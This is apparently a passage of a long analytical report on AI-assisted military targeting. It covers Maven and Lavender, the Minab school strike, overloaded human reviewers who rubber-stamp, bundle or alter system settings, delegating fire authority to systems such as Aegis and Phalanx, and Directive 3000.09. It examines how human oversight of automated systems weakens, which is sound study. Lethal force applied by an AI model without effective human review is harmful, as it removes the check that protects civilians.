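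At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or 37 days for a hundred reviewers working ten hours a day. That is a large effort, but Kochavi said the targeting division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. To make time for the longer reviews, commanders would have had to move staff from other work or accept fewer strikes in the first month.

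The 20-second check would have caught few of the errors. If 10 percent of the 37,000 entries were errors, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. If a fifth of them were women, a reviewer who checked only whether each person was male would have removed 740 of the errors and left 2,960. Such a check rarely rejects a correct entry, so it improves the list slightly, but it can't distinguish a militant from any other man.

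Many civilian deaths resulted from strikes that the rules allowed, so longer reviews would not have prevented every death. According to +972's sources, each target file included an estimate of how many civilians an attack on a home was likely to kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack any target expected to kill five civilians or fewer. A reviewer with a whole day would have seen the same estimate and could still have approved the strike. One source also said that officers sometimes saved time by relying on a rough phone location, and that this killed civilians. More time would have helped in those cases if superiors had wanted reviewers to use it.

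### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its own large AI-assisted campaign on 28 February 2026, when it and Israel attacked Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, while the New York Times and others reported visible destruction of civilian sites.

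Named officials have confirmed that the forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture, and suggests which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. Since late 2024 it had included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which let commanders generate lists of targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

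Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that such tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". American officials value this speed because it gives Iran less time to rebuild.

The number of strikes doesn't show that reviewers had too little time. If a proper check took an hour, 35 people working ten hours a day could review 340 targets daily, and the American military has far more than 35 analysts. Calculating a workload index requires knowing how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how many targets they rejected. Klare gives none of these figures and says only that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target.

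NOTUS reported in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that leaders of the responsible House committees couldn't say how the military was using AI against Iran. Rob Wittman, a Republican member, was confident that a human was in the loop. He may well be right, but that person can still approve a target after only a glance.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that the campaign had already answered the question of whether AI-enabled warfare works. The remaining question, according to Stanley (2026), was how to extend it to more than three million users across the department. The campaign does show that American forces can find and strike targets very quickly with Maven. Whether they struck the right ones is a separate question, and the public evidence on it is thin and mostly old:

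- Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. The system has changed a great deal since then.
- Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced it, though other changes in the campaign could have caused that.

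### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children.

Within a week, an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible for the strike, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). That finding contradicted President Trump, as The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) points out. The military then opened a formal investigation. An official told Michigan Public (2026) that it would include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike.

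Investigators sent their findings to Cooper's headquarters, Central Command, in April, according to Egypt Independent. In early July the administration had not formally accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Democratic senators demanded the findings later that month, but the Pentagon still had not published them in late October.

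Unnamed officials have nevertheless described much of what went wrong. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls between the school and the base, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. Some analysts had noticed the change, but nobody entered it in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which is based largely on a Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder similarly reports that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the people choosing targets missed the note because the databases were not properly connected.

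Accounts of AI's role have changed over time. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. By September, officials familiar with the investigation were also blaming short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October, David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

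| Claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| A missile hit the school on 28 February | Established by video, images and witnesses |
| American forces fired it | A preliminary military finding, which officials described anonymously |
| The intelligence on the site was out of date | Unnamed officials, in several consistent reports |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's reporting |
| Short deadlines and reliance on AI contributed | Unnamed officials, through Bloomberg |
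| A human made the final decision | Petraeus's belief, and consistent with stated policy |

These claims can all be true. People could have failed to correct the record, Maven could have turned it into a recommendation, and an officer could have approved it. None of the reports says that the software misidentified a playground as a barracks. If the reports are right, the mistake was already in the database, and the software helped it lead quickly to a strike.

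Planners without AI can make the same kind of mistake. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the Chinese one at its old location. So the error in Minab might have happened without Maven. But software that builds long target lists from the same records lets planners act on many more old errors in a day.

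If there was a shortage of time in Minab, it also looks induced. A school can't move, and this one had looked like a school for years before the war, so someone could have checked it before the first day. Extra minutes just before the strike would have helped only if the reviewer used them to look at a recent image. A reviewer who went back to the database would have found the same wrong entry and become more confident in it.

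Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The UN mission's investigators said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but their conclusion is not a court verdict.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This was probably the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which also raises the loss of human control over life-and-death decisions. The witnesses were judging a risk, and their warning adds no new evidence about how long anyone spent reviewing targets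 in Iran.

### How overloaded reviewers keep up

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, try to predict what reviewers will do when they can't keep up and can't slow the flow. They compare them to the heroine of an American television comedy who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up and she falls behind, she hides the unwrapped chocolates in her mouth and clothes. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders someone to speed up the belt.

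Hill and Gerras expect overloaded reviewers to improvise, because colleagues will be too busy to help and military culture discourages giving up. They describe three ways reviewers might do this. Their only wartime evidence is two quotations from users of Lavender. They don't mention the war with Iran, so they probably wrote before it began.

A commander can save time by approving a group of recommendations at once instead of deciding on each, but then no longer knows what is in the group. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, a bundle of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one error. A commander who spends ten minutes on that bundle has 30 seconds for each target. Hill and Gerras argue that such a commander is really on the loop, even if the rules still describe a person in the loop.

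Bundling does no harm if somebody has already checked each item, and commanders have long approved lists that their staff prepared. Bundling becomes dangerous when the commander and the staff each assume that the other does the checking.

Hill and Gerras give no example of bundling, but reports from Gaza describe something close to it. According to +972's sources, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. The "Collateral Damage 5" directive was likewise a single decision covering a whole class of strikes. Senior officers chose these policies, whereas Hill and Gerras are concerned with people who group decisions because they are overwhelmed, but the effect on human review is much the same.

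Reviewers defer too much when they open each recommendation but accept it without the scrutiny that the procedure requires. One user of Lavender said that he did dozens of these reviews a day and "had zero added value as a human", apart from giving a stamp of approval.

Deference is the best supported of the three, although the battlefield evidence comes from anonymous sources. The experiments on time pressure mostly found that hurried people rely more on a machine's advice, but few people accepted it blindly. Targeting units may face pressures that are absent in a laboratory. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that reviewers copy the lenient habits of respected colleagues, especially when superiors reward those habits. Talbert, an officer in the US Army Reserve, warns about the phrase "The AI already checked that", which is heard in operations centres. A reviewer who believes it has no reason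 to look for the analyst's missing note or the playground in the satellite picture.

**Changing the settings.** Reviewers may also alter the system without permission so it sends them less work. Hill and Gerras list four settings reviewers could change: how urgent a decision is, how long the reviewer has to respond, how much information the screen shows, and which decisions the AI handles alone.

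Allowing more time to respond could improve the check, though other units may then act on outdated information. Showing reviewers less information makes the check faster but weaker. Letting the AI handle more decisions alone removes the check for those cases. The four reviewers in the earlier example have time to check 40 of 100 recommendations a day. If they change the settings so that only 40 reach them, their workload index falls to 100 percent and the backlog disappears. To their commander, the unit appears to have solved its problem, but the other 60 recommendations now go ahead without review.

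Hill and Gerras give no example of reviewers of AI recommendations doing this. The closest case from air defence is the operator on USS Stark who switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily. He wanted to stop a nuisance rather than clear a queue, but his example makes the prediction believable. Investigators could easily check for such changes if the system recorded who altered each setting and when.

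### Whether to drop the approval or slow the pace

Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will almost certainly fail in high-intensity war. They expect delays to compound. When one person is late, the next decision rests on older information, so it is worse or needs more checking, which adds to the delay. If reviewers improvise to escape the queue, the army gets neither machine speed nor human judgement. Hill and Gerras think AI systems that can kill without human approval are probably inevitable, though they say they take no pleasure in arguing this.

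They also question whether having a person in the loop makes war more humane. In research by Shane Schweitzer and others, people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. If the same effect occurs with military targets, a reviewer may care less about a person on a machine's list. An AI designed to weigh the risk to civilians might then choose more compassionately than a reviewer using a system that only recommends. But judging job applicants is very different from reviewing military targets, and an army would still have to build such an AI and show that it worked.

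The argument that commanders have too little time to check automated recommendations is strongest for a war between major powers, in which swarms of drones attack faster than anyone can respond and delay can get a unit killed. But the evidence offered for it comes from Gaza, where Israel was fighting a much weaker enemy and largely chose how many targets to attack each day. If true, the Gaza accounts show that reviewers stop checking when superiors reward output, but not that it was impossible to give them more time.

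Removing the approval would also leave the errors in place. An autonomous system working from the database that listed the Minab school as a military site could have attacked the school faster. Hill and Gerras are right that a 20-second approval protects almost nobody, but an army can give people more time to review each target.

Amoroso and colleagues want governments to do so, and to restrain the race to fight at AI speed altogether. Talbert wants to keep only certain parts of the process slow. He would let machines act quickly against missiles and drone swarms, where a delay of seconds can be fatal, but would protect human judgement in deliberate strikes.

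Commanders would match the pace to the reviewers by releasing only as many targets each day as the staff can properly check. If American reviewers could have checked 200 targets a day, attacking 13,000 would have taken 65 days instead of 38. Iran would have had nearly four more weeks to move equipment, repair air defences and fire its remaining missiles, and people would have died as a result. Advocates of a slower pace should include this harm in their case.

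The army could delay only the strikes that can wait, which would slow the campaign much less than a uniform limit. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a factory will still be there next week, and the White House's count included 1,450 industrial targets. Reviewers could deal with launchers first and check factories as time allowed.

Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, takes a position between these two. He accepts that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but concludes that they should redesign it and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human. In British practice, a legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether it should. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a community against the troops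 who depend on it. Software that verifies a building's identity in seconds does little to shorten the policy discussion, so an army that sets its pace by the legal question alone will leave too little time for it.

For the campaigns in Gaza and Iran, slowing the pace of deliberate strikes seems the better answer, because the attacker could usually wait and the errors killed people who posed no threat. Slowing down would not help a crew under attack by a drone swarm, because the enemy sets the pace and a crew that checks every drone may be destroyed before it finishes.

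## Settling the decision in advance or handing it to the machine

A crew with no time to judge during an attack can do some of the judging beforehand. Pre-delegation means authorizing a subordinate or a machine in advance to act under stated conditions. The commander decides days earlier which threats justify force, and during the attack the crew or the machine only has to check whether those conditions are met.

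Armed forces did this long before they had computers. Rules of engagement are orders about when a force may shoot, and American rules allow self-defence against a hostile act or a demonstrated hostile intent. Air-defence commanders also set a weapons control state, which applies to many crews at once:

| State | What a crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |
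| Weapons tight | Only aircraft it has identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft it has not identified as friendly |

The difference between weapons tight and weapons free matters most for an unidentified aircraft. If a crew runs out of time to identify it, they must hold fire under weapons tight but may shoot under weapons free. A commander who moves from tight to free therefore shortens the check for every crew and shifts the risk of an unfinished check from the defenders to whoever is in the aircraft.

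Commanders can also delegate to a person. Under a US Navy practice called command by negation, a subordinate reports an intended action and goes ahead unless a superior objects. In the most extreme known case, President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him, according to declassified documents. That made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also meant more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

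On the destroyer, the captain could order the officer to start her checks when an unidentified boat is still 5,000 metres short of the range at which it could hit the carrier. The boat would take 250 seconds to cover that distance. Reading the recommendation, giving the order and the weapon's flight would take 45 seconds, leaving her 205 for checks that take 150. The captain could also allow her to fire without calling him if the boat has not answered, the signal's bearing matches and the satellite image is less than an hour old. He has to decide in advance what she should do if a check is unfinished, or she will have to decide that herself with little time left.

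### How Aegis can fire without a further order

Some attacks leave too little time even for a well-prepared officer. A missile skimming the waves may first appear on a ship's radar about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres a second in 28. Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, has a mode for such attacks. Scharre describes in *Army of None* how it works:

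1. **Setting the conditions.** Officers write what the Navy calls doctrine statements, and the captain approves them. A statement defines a threat by measurements such as its speed, altitude and direction, and whether it answers as a friend. The crew can prepare several for different situations.
2. **Choosing the mode.** There are four. In Manual, people direct the engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM automate more of the work, but a person still has to take the decision to fire. Auto-Special needs no such decision.
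3. **Firing.** In Auto-Special, Aegis compares the tracks with the active statements and launches missiles at those that match.
4. **Stopping.** The crew can halt an engagement, or turn a fire inhibit switch that prevents any missile from launching.

The crew is in the loop in the first three modes and on the loop in Auto-Special. Switching to Auto-Special is the last decision anyone has to make before the system fires, and it may come before a target exists. Whoever makes the switch therefore needs to know what else is in the sky. The Patriot crew that shot down an F/A-18 found that an order can feel like preparation but amount to permission to fire.

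The Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles, can search for, track and engage targets on its own. A missile 1.5 kilometres away and travelling at 300 metres a second would reach the ship in five seconds. An officer needs that long just to read a recommendation, so the crew has to decide beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself.

### The pilot who brakes too late

In *Situation-Adaptive Autonomy for Time-Critical Takeoff Decisions* (2000), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, studied who should hold authority in a different emergency. An airliner is speeding down the runway when an alert indicates an engine failure. The pilot can reject the take-off by braking, or continue and fly on the remaining engine.

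Before takeoff, the crew looks up a decision speed, called V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin braking and still be sure of stopping on the runway. If an alert sounds just before V1, the right response is to brake, but by the time the pilot has understood the alert and reacted, the aircraft may be going too fast to stop safely. The pilot can then run off the end of the runway even though braking was the correct decision when the alert sounded.

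Inagaki compared the losses to expect under human and machine authority, and concluded that neither the pilot nor the machine should have authority throughout the take-off. It should pass between them depending on the situation. A simplified version of the comparison uses five quantities:

- p is the probability that the alert is true.
- q is the probability that the pilot brakes too late.
- d is the share of false alerts that the pilot recognises in time to continue.
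- F is the cost of a needless stop.
- M is the cost of braking too late.

A machine that brakes at once on every alert before V1 has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. The pilot's expected loss is pqM + (1 − p)(1 − d)F, if we ignore the rare case of braking too late for a false alert. Machine authority is safer if:

p × q × M > (1 − p) × d × F

This is the rule for when the officer should stop waiting and fire. In both cases, human judgement helps by catching false alarms, but it risks a late response.

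In the next table, V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second. The pilot recognises half of all false alerts, and braking too late is 20 times as bad as a needless stop. The chances of braking too late are invented, and losses are in units of F.

| Speed at the alert | Time until V1 | Chance that the pilot is late | Loss if 80% of alerts are true: pilot / machine | Loss if 10% are true: pilot / machine |
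|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 10 seconds | 0% | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.90 |
| 130 knots | 2.5 seconds | 5% | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| 136 knots | 1 second | 50% | 8.10 / 0.20 | 1.45 / 0.90 |

At 100 knots the pilot should decide, because there is time to recognise a false alert. At 136 knots the machine does better even if the alert is unreliable. At 130 knots the answer depends on how reliable the alert is. If 80 percent of alerts are true, the machine should have authority if the pilot's chance of being late exceeds 0.6 percent. If only 10 percent are true, the threshold rises to 22.5 percent.

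The model leaves out much of what a pilot may know, such as that the aircraft has also hit a flock of birds or that the runway ahead is blocked. A simpler remedy for late braking is for the captain to let go of the thrust levers at V1, so that nobody is tempted to stop after that point. Airlines have in effect settled the decision in advance while leaving it with the pilot. This doesn't always work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to take-off safety reviewed accidents and incidents in which an aircraft overran the runway after a rejected take-off, and in more than half of them the stop began above V1.

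### Why the answer differs for weapons

One reason to let a machine reject a take-off is that a needless stop usually does little harm. Mistakenly firing a Phalanx at floating debris also does little harm, while failing to fire at a real missile could kill many of the crew. It therefore makes sense to let the Phalanx fire on its own authority even if it is often wrong, provided that nobody else is in the line of fire.

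Sinking a harmless boat is far worse. If it is twenty times as bad as missing an attacker, firing unchecked on a 94 percent score does more harm than never firing, so the captain should not let the machine fire on its own, however little time he has. He would need better sensors, stricter conditions or a ship further from danger.

Lack of time justifies handing a decision to a machine only if the machine would do better than what would happen if nobody decided. People usually compare a fast machine with a slow person and forget to ask what happens if neither fires.

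### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The US Air Force has tested machines against people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. It reports that machines recommended courses of action up to 90 percent faster than people using traditional methods. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were valid, compared with 97 percent for the machines.

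The Air Force counted an option as valid if it was viable and tactically sound, meaning roughly that the forces could carry it out and that it made military sense. Its announcement did not explain who judged this or by what criteria. The 97 percent was the best tool's score, so a typical tool would score lower. Results were less impressive earlier in the series. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that machines had produced more options than people, and much sooner, but not all of them were viable.

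Even with those reservations, the difference is large. If it holds up in operations, a staff that drafts every option by hand will be slower and make more mistakes. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves about two, and the commander could use some of the 17 minutes saved to validate the options.

But the experiments support delegating the search for options much more than the authority to use force. A plan to bomb a building can be viable and tactically sound even if the building is a school. To justify delegating the authority to use force, the Air Force would have to test whether machines do better than people at deciding which targets to attack, including when the data about the target is wrong. It would also have to account for the harm from each mistake, because an error rate of 3 percent, which is excellent for drafts that a planner will read, may be terrible for attacks that nobody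 will review.

### Cases the conditions did not cover

Preset conditions work best when attacks resemble the ones they were designed for. In February 1991, Iraqi forces fired a missile at the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait, and the Missouri released chaff. According to a later Pentagon report, a Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri. Releasing chaff and leaving the gun in automatic were both sensible precautions, but using them so close together was dangerous.

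Conditions written in advance reflect what the commander expects at the time. The crew of the Stark thought an Iraqi attack on an American warship unlikely. If their captain had set conditions for automatic fire that spring, he might well have exempted Iraqi aircraft, and the system would then have ignored the attacking fighter, as the crew did. An enemy who works out the conditions can also exploit them, by staying just below the speed that counts as a threat or by sending cheap drones that meet every condition until the ship has used up its missiles.

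Software that learns from data adds another difficulty, because it can change after the commander has approved it. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that armed forces have good reason to retrain models on recent battlefield data, but that small changes in the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand. Testing one version can take longer than developing the next. A captain who switches on an automatic mode may therefore be relying on tests of an earlier version of the software.

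Handing a decision to the machine also moves some judgement to people outside the chain of command. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. The captain chooses the speed that counts as a threat, but an engineer may have decided how the software estimates speed from a poor radar return.

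### When a veto is too short to use

One compromise is to let the machine act unless someone objects. On a widely used scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out, and at level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person. Inagaki and his colleagues proposed a level between them, 6.5, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and does it immediately. The announcement keeps the person from being surprised, and the machine doesn't risk acting too late by waiting for an objection.

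Their proposal is more honest than a veto that an officer has no time to use. Suppose the destroyer's system fires at the boat after ten seconds unless the officer stops it. Her quickest check takes 40 seconds, so if she starts from nothing she can only guess. In those ten seconds the boat travels another 200 metres and she gets no new evidence, yet an inquiry could say she had the chance to intervene.

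A short veto period can still help someone who already has a reason to use it. If the carrier's staff know that their own aircraft are returning, they need only a second or two to order the cruiser to hold fire. The crew has to do its checking before the veto period begins, so it needs a current picture of its surroundings and somebody free to monitor it. Both are hard to maintain through a long, quiet watch.

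### What Directive 3000.09 allows

American policy makes a special allowance for attacks that leave no time. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. A weapon is exempt from this senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises it.
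- It selects and attacks "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
- It is for local defence against attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack is one with more weapons than the defenders can handle at once.
- It protects an installation with people in it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft.

A ship's gun that shoots down missiles fits easily. The boat is a harder case because it is equipment with people on board. The directive also does not define "time-critical" or state a number of seconds, so it is unclear whether a 90-second window qualifies.

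The exemption covers only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides.

The definition of supervision requires that operators be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under a literal reading, a weapon that gives operators too little time to use their veto is not operator-supervised and should lose the exemption. The department could make this explicit by requiring developers to show in tests that operators can stop a mistaken engagement in time.

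The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for an urgent military need, although, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the department now has to report waivers of the directive to the defence committees in Congress. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt if they have no mode intended to be autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, since they are technically able to act alone. Doctrine and policy could be weak restraints under enough time pressure, although the directive does require commanders to get approval before using a weapon outside its exempt role.

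Software that only recommends targets is outside the directive because it isn't a weapon system. CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

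These rules come from the January 2023 text, which may not last much longer. June's presidential memorandum required an update by 3 September, but on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage senior review as in force, so the 2023 exemption probably was too. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the same memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and reverses several earlier oversight requirements, which suggests that a new version would loosen the review.

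Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in June that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the department would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Patriot's record in 2003 partly supports his warning, since the people most at risk from an automatic air-defence weapon are often the pilots on its own side.

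According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate's draft of the 2027 bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the department could no longer drop the requirement by revising its own directive. An expert quoted in Small Wars Journal called this a step forward but feared that, without ways to hold people accountable, it might preserve only the appearance of human control.

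## Ways to keep human checks effective

A law that requires human judgement does not give reviewers more time to exercise it. If four people receive 100 recommendations a day and a proper check takes an hour, someone still has to reduce the number of recommendations, shorten the check or decide which recommendations get less attention.

### Matching the flow to the reviewers

A commander can cap the daily number of recommendations at what the staff can validate, and accept that this will mean fewer attacks. The cap should leave spare time for cases that take much longer than average.

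The case for a cap rests mainly on arithmetic. The closest experiments are on adaptive automation, which takes over more of a person's work when their workload rises. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined studies from industrial settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, recommend it for teams in fields such as defence and disaster response.

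A lower workload doesn't necessarily mean better checks. If the software takes over approvals when the queue grows, the workload falls because nobody is checking. It would be better for the software to collect the images for each file or stop sending new cases. Neerincx and colleagues also want teams to plan in advance when people will be able to intervene in ethically sensitive or high-impact decisions.

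Reviewers should probably help decide when the software takes over a task. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on simulated tasks. The aviators understood the situation better, and relied on the automation more appropriately, when they chose to hand over a task than when the automation took over on its own. But an overloaded reviewer may want to hand over too much, so reviewers should not be able to hand over approvals.

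### Giving difficult cases more time

Reviewers can also divide the same hours unequally among the recommendations. Suppose 20 of the day's 100 recommendations are doubtful and 5 of those are wrong, while the other 80 look straightforward but also contain 5 errors. Suppose a 15-minute check catches 40 percent of errors, a 24-minute check catches 50 percent and an hour-long check catches 90 percent. The four reviewers have 2,400 minutes in total.

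| Cases | Equal time | Errors caught | Sorted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 doubtful | 24 minutes each | 2.5 | 60 minutes each | 4.5 |
| 80 straightforward | 24 minutes each | 2.5 | 15 minutes each | 2 |
| All 100 | 2,400 minutes | 5 | 2,400 minutes | 6.5 |

Sorting helps even more if the doubtful cases are also the ones where a mistake would kill the most people. In ARI's article, Viteznik suggests longer reviews when an action is hard to reverse, many civilians are nearby, or the type of target is especially ambiguous. By those criteria, striking a house would get more time than jamming a radar.

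This approach depends on somebody recognising the difficult cases. The database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a program that sorted targets by their database labels might have put it among the straightforward ones. Sorting should therefore also use signs that do not depend on the label, such as when someone last examined the site. Reviewers could also spend the full hour on a random sample of the straightforward cases. Many errors in that sample would show that the sorting was not working.

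### Showing the evidence that exposes errors fastest

An officer who can't finish every check should start with the one that exposes the most errors per second. Suppose taking the bearing would expose 50 percent of false alarms in 50 seconds, hailing the boat by radio would expose 30 percent in 60 seconds, and finding out the satellite image's age would expose 10 percent in 40 seconds. Those rates are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 percent of false alarms per second, so the officer should start with the bearing.

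A better screen could give her time for all three checks. If it drew the signal's bearing as a line on the map, she might need 5 seconds to see whether the line passed through the boat. If it showed the image's age in the corner, she might need 2 seconds to read it. With the 60-second radio call, the three checks would take 67 seconds instead of 150, which fits within the 75 she has.

To build such a screen, designers have to learn how the software tends to fail. They also have to show the sensor's original reading, because a reading that the software had adjusted to fit its conclusion would make a wrong recommendation look better supported than it is.

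### Whether transparency helps

Displaying the bearing is a form of transparency, which means showing people how a machine works, what it is doing or why it recommends something. Wickens and his colleagues reviewed 15 studies of transparency. It reduced the harm from automation failures in 12 of them, sometimes to nothing, and did not increase it in any. Lowering the degree of automation also reduces this harm but gives up some of the benefits of automation. Wickens asked whether transparency might reduce the harm without that loss.

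The count shows the direction of the effects but not their size. It also combines very different measures, including training people in how the automation can fail, displaying its confidence, explaining a particular recommendation and showing the raw data. Raw data is the most useful of these for validation, because it is evidence about the boat itself.

Other reviews are more mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 studies. When people had to accept or reject a machine's proposals, transparency generally helped them tell good proposals from bad ones without adding to their workload. But 12 of the studies used non-experts. In one study, pilots verified proposed plans less when the automation was more transparent, which suggests that people can rely on an explanation instead of checking.

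In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This result doesn't directly contradict Wickens, who counted effects on the harm caused by failures rather than on performance in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that any particular display will help. A TorCHI summary of a talk by Rajabiyazdi adds that different ways of providing transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar settings.

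Individual experiments suggest why the results vary. In one (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*), 131 students used an aid that was right 75 percent of the time to choose uncrewed vehicles for missions. They decided faster and more accurately when they could see how the aid had assessed each vehicle. Telling them whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve their accuracy overall. When the aid's stated confidence was lower, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

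Tatasciore and colleagues also report that in two of their group's earlier experiments, transparency made people more inclined to agree with the aid. People became better at telling correct advice from incorrect, but mostly by accepting more of the correct advice. This improvement makes a system more productive but doesn't necessarily help people catch more of its errors.

Transparency displays, which showed the automation's state and reasons, raised the Army aviators' workload and left them with a poorer understanding of the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend providing such information selectively or when the pilot asks for it. Their displays explained why the automation was taking over a task, so the result is more a reason to avoid clutter than a reason not to show a bearing. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only people with better control of their attention benefited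 from transparency.

Transparency also takes time to use, and in the experiment with a 12-second limit it did not make up for the time pressure. Designers should put one or two decisive pieces of evidence on the main screen, leave the rest a click away, and test whether crews then catch more errors.

### Letting people see the automation fail

Wickens compares showing operators a failure in training to an inoculation, because the first failure on duty is then not the first they have seen. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, tested the idea with 88 engineering students running the simulated life-support system. The researchers warned all of them to check every diagnosis, and half also saw the diagnostic program make a mistake early in the session. When the program gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of those 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had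 been warned but had never seen it fail.

But the benefit may fade. The next table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis, grouped by how many correct ones they had seen just before it.

| Correct diagnoses just before the error | Had never seen a failure | Had seen an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they are a reason to repeat the training. A crew may see hundreds of correct recommendations between exercises.

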